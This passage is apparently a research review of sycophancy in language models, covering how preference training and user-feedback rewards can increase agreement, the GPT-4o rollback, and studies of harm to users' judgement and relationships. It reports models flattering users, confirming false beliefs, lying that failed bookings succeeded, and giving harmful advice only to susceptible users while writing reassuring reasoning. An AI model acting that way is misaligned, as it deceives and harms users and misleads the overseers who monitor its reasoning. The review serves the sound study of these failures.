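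"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive the answers were. It then fitted a formula much like Bradley–Terry, in which an answer's score is the sum of the effects of its features. The formula predicted 71.3% of the human choices not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

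No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also helped. If answers with a feature win 56% of otherwise even comparisons, the feature adds 0.24 to the reward. When a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers that differ only in that feature, ideal training at β = 0.1 makes it favour the one with the feature by 92% to 8%.

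The feature covers preferences as well as beliefs, so a rater who rewarded an answer for doing what the user asked could have added to its effect. Also, when the user is right, an answer that matches their views is true.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions, so an answer could not both agree with the user and be true. Five crowd workers per pair chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had no internet access, and they weren't the people who supposedly held the misconceptions.

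The reward model behind Claude 2 behaved similarly. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above a correction without one 95% of the time, but some of that is probably a preference for answers that give reasons. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore measures how raters and reward models respond to very convincing flattery, which strong training pressure might eventually produce.

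### When training increases agreement

Training on raters who lean towards agreement doesn't automatically make a model agree more. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out exactly when it does. They start from the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers.

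Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for any other answer. The trained model's rate of agreement is then the average of g × exp(r/β) / Z over the reference model's answers. Subtracting the old rate, which is the average of g, leaves

change in agreement = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance over the reference model's answers. So training raises agreement exactly when agreement is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the answers the model was already giving. The same formula works for any other behaviour one can score, such as length.

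Write p for the reference model's rate of agreement, m₁ for the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, and m₀ for its average over the rest. The formula becomes

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose every answer that agrees with the user has a lead of 0.85 over every answer that doesn't agree, the same lead B has over A. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.33 and m₀ is 1. If the reference model agrees half the time, Z is 1.67 and the change is 0.25 × 1.33 / 1.67, or 20 percentage points, so agreement rises to 70%. If the reference model agrees 2% of the time, agreement rises by 2.5 points, to about 4.5%.

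Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge hardly changes, because p × (1 − p) is close to zero. That is true at β = 1, but confidence protects the model much less when the penalty is weak.

| Agreement before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 20% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 83% |

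Real rewards vary from answer to answer, so whether training raises or lowers agreement can depend on β. With a strong penalty (large β), only the average rewards matter, and agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. The few highest-scoring answers matter most when the penalty is weak. Suppose half of the reference model's answers agree with the user, each with a reward of 1, and the other half correct the user. Nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0, and one in ten is so well written that it has a reward of 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and at β = 2 training raises agreement from 50% to 55%. At β = 0.5 most answers are the well-written corrections, and agreement falls to 15%. If the rare, very high-scoring answers were flattery instead, a weak penalty would raise agreement.

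The rewards come from raters' choices. If those choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the average reward for agreeing answers and the average reward for correcting ones equals the average log odds that raters pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one. This gap can be positive even if raters favour neither side of any debate. If they favour whatever the user believes, the reward model can learn to reward agreement from data in which users hold opposite beliefs.

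### Testing the theory on reward models

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They took prompts from Sharma and colleagues' tests, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the chatbot's own. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user's position and 64 putting accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored every answer.

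The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but on this large minority the reward models would push a chatbot to confirm the user's mistake.

The instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. Agreeing answers could have sounded more encouraging or hedged less, and the researchers didn't control for length. A few prompts also contain nothing to correct, such as one where the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and guesses that it's blue.

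The second test used *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This selects for high reward without changing the model. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. If a model gives answers A and B equally often and B always scores higher, picking the best of four answers returns B 94% of the time.

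The researchers divided the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement, then applied best-of-N to a separate model trained by imitation but not RLHF. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. After PPO training, the same model was also more sycophantic than before.

The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so some match was likely. The result still shows that a bias measured on answers one model was instructed to give carries over to another model's ordinary answers.

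The dependence on the prompt also helps explain some mixed results from 2023. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chatbot repeated users' errors less often and its answers depended less on users' guesses. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' errors more often. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so the researchers inferred that pretraining and imitation probably contributed too.

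"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested whether the reward model would score a truthful answer highest if one was available. It sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and kept the one with the highest reward. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge choosing from the same answers would have reduced this to about 25%.

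### A penalty on agreement

A developer could cancel the tilt by subtracting something from the reward of agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from raising agreement with a false belief:

penalty = β × log(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if this is negative

If the lead is a constant 0.85, the penalty is also 0.85 and cancels it. The resulting policy is the closest one to ordinary RLHF, measured by KL divergence, that doesn't agree more often than the reference model did. It doesn't agree less often either, so a model that confirmed a false belief half the time before training will still do so afterwards.

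Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It tests neither penalty, but cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N sampling then selected less sycophantic answers.

Either version needs a detector for agreement during training, but users often imply their position through tone or how they frame a question, and a reply can subtly endorse it while sounding neutral. Training would also favour any sycophantic answers the detector missed, which would repeat the overoptimisation problem with a different score.

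The detector must also flag agreement only when the user is wrong, since a chatbot should agree with users who are right. A system that can reliably tell when users are wrong could reward correct answers directly, so the penalty seems most useful where a developer has a set of known misconceptions to train on. It helps little with the café question, because nobody involved in training knows whether the plan is a mistake.

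### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

Paid raters don't necessarily share the user's belief. They might still favour an answer that agrees with it, because it seems supportive or because they happen to make the same mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the effect of shared mistakes is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, and that training on such ratings therefore produces more sycophancy. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings of this kind.

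OpenAI added these ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in an update that reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably added to the increase in sycophancy.

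OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave each reward signal, but an invented example shows how a moderate change in them could matter. In this example, the main signal scores corrections 0.4 higher than agreement, while users' ratings score agreement 0.85 higher than corrections. Corrections score 0.275 higher overall when the main signal has 90% of the weight, but agreement scores 0.10 higher when it has 60%. If the model starts out equally likely to correct or agree and β = 0.1, it agrees 6% of the time under the first weighting and 73% under the second.

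Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched the model.

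By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The company also said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good.

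This is the company's own early assessment of an update that changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. It is better evidence about the A/B tests, which tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and so relied on the same kind of reaction that the new reward was already optimising. A model that had learned to please users would do well on these tests even if it gave bad advice.

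### Rewarding longer conversations

A developer can also use users' behaviour as the reward, without asking them for feedback. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Chai did this in an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Chai trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, wrote four candidate replies to each message, and users saw the one with the highest score.

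Chai used the reward model only to choose which reply people saw, and didn't train the chatbot on its scores. The average conversation still became up to 70% longer. In one 30-day experiment on new users, Chai compared three kinds of reward model with a version that had none.

| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
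| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most produced the lowest user retention of the three. One commercial measure was therefore a poor guide to another, and whether the conversations benefited users is a separate question. Chai also tried predicting star ratings, but 84% of these were the maximum of four stars, and this approach lengthened conversations by at most about 10%.

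Irvine and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy or well-being, so their experiment doesn't show that the selected replies were more agreeable. The labels are a problem because the method marks the last reply or two of every conversation as failures. A reply that bored the user gets the same label as one that settled their question or one they received just before going to bed.

### Learning which users to please

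When users rate responses, the conversation reveals something about the person giving the rating, whereas it usually reveals nothing about a paid rater. The covariance formula applies to each prompt separately, so if a prompt shows what kind of user is asking, training can raise agreement for users who reward it and lower it for users who don't.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to test how training on approval changes a chatbot. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model. The conversations covered personal problems, travel booking, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics. When all the simulated users rewarded bad conduct, the chatbot learned it within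 a few rounds. It encouraged harmful choices, agreed with extreme political views, and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the personal-problem conversations susceptible, meaning that they would approve of a reply that encouraged something harmful. The other 98% rewarded good advice. The trained chatbot gave good advice to the 98% and harmful encouragement to the 2%, using cues in what each user had written about themselves. It did this even when the text didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

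A change in how a chatbot treats a small share of its users is hard to see in an average, because even a complete reversal for 2% of users moves the overall figure by at most 2 percentage points. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

Safeguards had mixed results. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot began talking users out of their trips instead. When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's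 well-being, so a developer checking the reasoning for bad intent could easily have been reassured.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, not real ones, and chose settings where they expected problems. In one setting, simulated users had a good experience after taking a harmful step, which the researchers call unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result requires only that a small minority of real users would reward bad advice, which is plausible. But it also requires a developer to train fairly directly on those users' reactions, without a main reward strong enough to suppress the behaviour.

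### How sycophantic models are in 2026

The most detailed measurements from 2026 cover open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training, which lets researchers see when sycophancy appears. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three such models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026). One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues back. Another measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third scores personal advice for excessive validation, vagueness and acceptance of the user's framing. "Final" includes any training after the preference stage.

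| Test and model | Pretrained | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer: SmolLM3 | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| Abandons correct answer: Olmo 3 | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Abandons correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Sides with opinion: SmolLM3 | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Sides with opinion: Olmo 3 | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
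| Sides with opinion: Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| Sycophantic advice: SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Sycophantic advice: Olmo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Sycophantic advice: Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

These rates are high, but the advice test counts any emotional validation as sycophantic, and some users in distress need validation. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and the mean change over all nine was close to zero. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on opinions, came from the final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which doesn't use preferences.

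So in these models, preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy. This fits the covariance formula, which predicts an increase only on prompts where the reward favours agreement. The result is also weak evidence about training on human approval, because at least some of Olmo 3's preference pairs came from labelling a larger model's answer as the better one. Still, in all three models' data, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones on a pattern of internal activity that the researchers linked to sycophancy.

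Human approval may also have influenced training earlier, through the imitation data. Larger commercial models generated much of that data, and those models had also been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that the term "sycophancy" covers two separate behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first behaviour, giving weight to a claim that appears with the question, is already present in pretrained models, which give more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable stranger. The second, giving up an answer because the user objects, is rare in pretrained models but appears in every later version, usually from the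 imitation stage onwards. Preference training then reduced this second behaviour in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

They also show that the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer, can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs the lead that the answer already had. If a claim reduces the lead by 3, measured in log odds, a pretrained model with a lead of 2 switches and a trained model with a lead of 6 doesn't, although the claim moved both equally. Post-training multiplied typical leads by two to twenty, so some models look more resistant to users only because they are more certain of all their answers, including the wrong ones.

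That certainty gave much less protection in conversation. When the user added "I think the answer is X" to the question, trained models switched to the wrong answer on 12–52% of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. When the user said it after the model had answered, the range was 61–100%, and several models gave up their firmest answers almost as readily as their weakest. Qwen2.5 was an exception, giving up nearly all of its weakest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

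Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, none of which is a leading commercial chatbot of 2026. Chatbots that reason at length before answering may respond differently from the models Yao and colleagues tested on single-letter answers.

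## Which parts of welfare the comparison leaves out

In the café example, the rater sees a prompt and two short answers. The user's savings, the friend who owns the café, and the user's habit of thinking such plans through affect the recorded preference only if the rater considers them. Theories of welfare differ on why these things matter, but almost all give each some weight, if only for its effect on how people feel.

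The table sorts seven parts of welfare by what a developer can learn about them from a bare comparison, in which raters pick the answer they like better with no further rules. "Missing" means the raters' choices carry no information about that part, "weak" means they carry a little, and "opposed" means raters tend to pick the answer that is worse for that part. The entries are judgements, and the evidence for some is thin. The last two rows go beyond the user's own welfare.

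| Part of welfare | Can the rater see it when choosing? | In a bare comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Later consequences | No, the rater can only forecast them | Missing; opposed if an answer can inflate the forecast |
| True beliefs | Only if the rater knows or checks the facts | Weak; opposed on some prompts where the user is mistaken |
| Control over one's own judgement and choices | The wording, but not the effect of many such replies | Weak; probably opposed in personal advice |
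| Competence | No, the rater sees the answer and not what the user can do afterwards | Missing |
| Relationships | No, the other person is absent | Missing; possibly opposed in conflicts |
| Interests of people and animals outside the conversation | Only if the answer makes the harm obvious | Weak |
| Fairness between groups | No, each rater knows only their own preference | Missing once the developer pools the clicks |

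### Later consequences and true beliefs

In the shopping experiments, customers gave nearly full marks to chatbots whose advice left them worse off, which shows that ratings can miss later consequences. Comparisons carry more information about true beliefs, because raters can sometimes check them. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Imitation training probably explains some of the difference, but a rater can at least check a summary against the source text.

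Nobody can check a claim about what the user's partner is secretly thinking. In the largest study of how chatbots might distort people's judgement, distorted beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and motives.

### Control over one's own judgement and choices

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers measured the potential for three kinds of distortion:

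- **Reality distortion.** The chatbot confirms or supplies false beliefs, for example by agreeing that the government is plotting against the user.
- **Value judgement distortion.** The user hands over moral judgements, such as whether they are a good person or whether their partner is "toxic".
- **Action distortion.** The user hands over decisions that depend on their values, for example by sending a partner a message the chatbot wrote.

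One Claude model filtered out technical work and other conversations that clearly didn't involve these patterns. A larger model rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard because the scale has only four levels.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts the severe rate at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and less than 1% of those on software development.

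The most common route to reality distortion was sycophantic validation. Users voiced a suspicion, the chatbot replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users built on it. In cases involving actions, the chatbot typically wrote complete scripts for messages to partners and relatives. Users had usually asked for these scripts, with questions such as "what should I say?", so the chatbot gave them what they wanted at the time.

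Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of all ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for each of the three kinds.

Ratings fell below the baseline when a user seemed to have acted on the chatbot's script or moral verdict. The measure itself partly produces this drop, because the classifier was designed to detect signs of regret. Ratings stayed above the baseline when users had adopted a false belief, so hindsight feedback would miss these users unless they learned the belief was false before rating the conversation.

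Conversations with the potential for harm don't always cause it, and the researchers found signs of actual distortion in far fewer conversations: 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because people who later regret a message may never return to say so. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical. The study also can't show how the same person would have rated a different reply. Many of the flagged conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who dislike a chatbot's replies probably leave sooner, which could by itself raise the ratings.

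The ratings also show only what a developer would reward by training on them directly, not what Claude's training rewarded. For evidence closer to Claude's actual training, the researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the next reply could distort the user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply. For each, they sampled 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the reward model to pick the best from sets of up to 32. Picking from larger sets barely changed the share of disempowering replies among those picked. Users seemed to like such replies, but this reward model neither favoured nor penalised them much.

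In one test conversation, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten and has a report due writes "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to eat, take a ten-minute break and work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating before returning to the report, but ends by asking what seems more doable. The reward model scored the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14. If these are treated as Bradley–Terry scores, they predict that 73% of raters would choose the first reply.

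It is hard to say those raters would be wrong. The decision is small, and the user asked for help because they were too tired to make it. Any harm would come from handing over such decisions every day for years, which a comparison of two replies does not include. The automatic grader in this test was also noisy, and sometimes graded identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase like "you know best".

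### Competence and other support for agency

A rater who compares two explanations of a statistics problem can't see whether the student could solve the next problem alone, and the answer that does all the work may well look more complete. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured how chatbots handle such requests, along with five other behaviours that they consider supportive of human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future through their own actions. They sent 25 models 500 simulated messages for each behaviour, and another model, o3, marked the replies.

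| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids manipulating values | States an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with money | 42.1% |
| Corrects misinformation | Sends a paragraph containing one error | 39.6% |
| Defers important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourages learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
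| Maintains social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Asks clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

In the learning tests, the typical reply explained each step and then gave the answer, even though the user had asked the model not to give it. Models that did this failed both to follow the request and to teach. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that training models to answer questions correctly may be the cause.

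No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models scored highest on deferring decisions (59.5%) and lowest on respecting unusual values (25.1%), while xAI's models scored 17.8% and 52.0% on the same measures. Scores could also fall sharply between generations. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%, so greater capability doesn't guarantee this behaviour. The benchmark doesn't compare models before and after preference training, and all the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier.

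Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people mark 900 of the replies. Agreement between one person and the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These people had a written list of faults to look for, so raters who just pick the answer they like better would probably give a developer even less information about agency.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable. An experienced user may want a useful answer immediately and find a clarifying question annoying, and a person may have good reasons to want a chatbot companion. Sturgeon and colleagues accept this and advise developers not to use the scores as a training target.

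### Relationships and people outside the conversation

When a user asks whether their partner is manipulative, the rater reads only the user's account. The partner can't correct that account or rate the reply. Among the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for value judgements, the most common subject was the character of someone in the user's life. The chatbot used labels such as "narcissistic" and "abusive", and some users ended relationships based on these judgements. Other researchers have tested whether agreeable chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict.

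The partner's absence is part of a wider pattern. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that affect people besides their main user. The usual chat format has a single role for all human input, and preference training usually combines feedback into one objective that doesn't represent different people's aims separately. An assistant can then expose one person's stored data to another, or draw sensitive conclusions about someone who has never used it.

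A sycophantic chatbot may not always leave outsiders worse off. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants that they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The chatbot affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. People also found the chatbot more trustworthy and more convincing. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

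This is only weak evidence that the chatbot had no effect. The results are compatible with anything from the chatbot lowering donations by about £10, compared with no advice, to raising them by about £1. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model was accommodating the user's view. That made its advice less favourable to the charity, though not necessarily worse, and the experiment can't show whether preference training caused the change.

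Animals can't be raters. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for users who never mentioned animal welfare. For a user who wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, the options included a bullfight, a flamenco show and a night tour of a palace. Across 13 such scenarios, picking at random would avoid animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 19%.

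The researchers had deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the request, so a low score may reflect attention to the user more than indifference to animals. A rater simply comparing two bookings would also see that the bullfight fits the request better. The models showed some concern for animals, but it was uneven. They avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time and a marine park in Orlando 1% of the time. They tended to avoid activities whose welfare problems had attracted more public attention (a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). This suggests that much of the concern comes from pretraining text, although the study didn't examine the models' training.

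### Fairness between groups

A rater can say which of two answers they prefer, but not how a policy would divide its benefits between groups. The developer can't work this out from pooled choices either, because the pooled data doesn't record who made each one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM data, finds that a binary choice also loses distinctions people make when they describe their preferences in their own words.

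*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer who knows each group's preferences could limit the harm to any one group. It measures a person's welfare as the utility a model adds compared with choosing between two answers at random. In the earlier invented population, 60% of users slightly prefer answer x (0.6 against 0.5) and 40% strongly prefer answer y (1 against 0). A model that always gives x adds 0.05 for each person in the majority and takes 0.5 from each person in the minority. If the developer lets no group lose more than 0.1 per person, the model can give x at most 60% of the time.

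Their main theorem makes it practical to apply such limits to a whole model. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the answers, a single list of numbers summarises everything the model does that affects anyone's welfare, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers. The developer can then use standard methods to search for the highest total welfare within the limits. Someone still has to choose the groups and the limits. The utilities also come from people's choices, so the method can share benefits more fairly but can't account for consequences that nobody considered when choosing.

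### What rules, labels and safety training put back

Developers of deployed chatbots seldom rely on comparisons alone. Even in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues defined a harmless model as one that doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm "to people or the environment", which includes people outside the conversation. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It did no better on two tests of social bias, so including a harm in the definition didn't guarantee that the model would improve on it.

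Anthropic's early work went further and used separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) warns that a model trained only to be helpful may help people cause harm, while one trained too heavily to avoid harm gives safe answers that don't address what the person needs.

Later safety work covers more of the missing interests. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a set of preference data with safety labels, grades environmental damage on a scale from badly sorted household waste to widespread ecological destruction, and has a similar scale for psychological harm. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024), a system for moderating AI behaviour, includes harm to animals and damage to ecosystems among its categories. A rater who has such a list doesn't have to think of these harms unprompted.

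Some evidence suggests that training of this kind changes models' preferences. Nguyen (2026) found in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* that, in several families of open models, a preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones is small or close to zero in pretrained models and emerges during post-training. The finding covers post-training as a whole, so training on comparisons may account for only part of the change.

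Written principles and instructions can also lead a model to take outsiders into account. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's guidance that Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. In the travel experiment, Brazilek and colleagues replaced the neutral instructions with those of a company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. The models then avoided animal exploitation 17 to 77 percentage points more often, with an average increase of 48 points. They could already identify the harm, but most gave it little weight until the company's instructions mentioned it.

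These measures mainly protect third parties, or prevent harm that is visible in a single answer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes a view, based on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people may use AI however they wish as long as they don't harm others. A developer who followed this view would protect the friend and the bull but leave users to look after their own competence and judgement. Losses of competence and judgement are also the hardest to label, because each reply may be harmless by itself. The reward model in the disempowerment study had been trained for harmlessness and honesty as well as helpfulness, but it still did little to discourage replies that took over the user's decisions.

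## Effects on relationships, dependence and the variety of ideas

To show that preference training changes people's lives, researchers have to show that the training gives a chatbot some trait, such as sycophancy, and that the trait affects its users. Most experiments test only the effect of the trait. Researchers take one finished model, instruct it to agree with some participants and not with others, and compare the two groups. This can show how sycophancy affects people, but not how much of a commercial chatbot's sycophancy comes from raters' choices. In the open models discussed earlier, preference training wasn't the main source of sycophancy.

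A more direct test would randomly assign people to one of two versions of the same model, from before or after preference training. One early experiment on essay writing came close to this, but none of the trials on relationships and loneliness described here did.

### Agreement and willingness to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) by measuring how often 11 chatbots endorse what users have done or plan to do. They collected about 3,000 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly on Reddit and a few in advice columns. Their headline figure is that the chatbots affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

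The 49 is a gap in percentage points. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of 48 points. The models were therefore more than twice as likely to endorse the user. The 49 appears to be the average of this gap and the gaps on two other tests, which were 51 and 47 points.

These rates count only answers that gave a clear verdict. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study, 57–86% of the models' answers gave no clear verdict, depending on the model, compared with 68% of people's. Of all answers, about 25% of the models' and 12% of people's endorsed the user. The gap was wider for open disapproval, at 3% of the models' answers and 19% of people's. Reddit's most popular replies may be blunter than a friend would be, which could explain part of this difference.

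The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third test used statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of these when they took a clear position, but this test had no human comparison.

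Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as justified in half of the experiment and as unjustified in the other half. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

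| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

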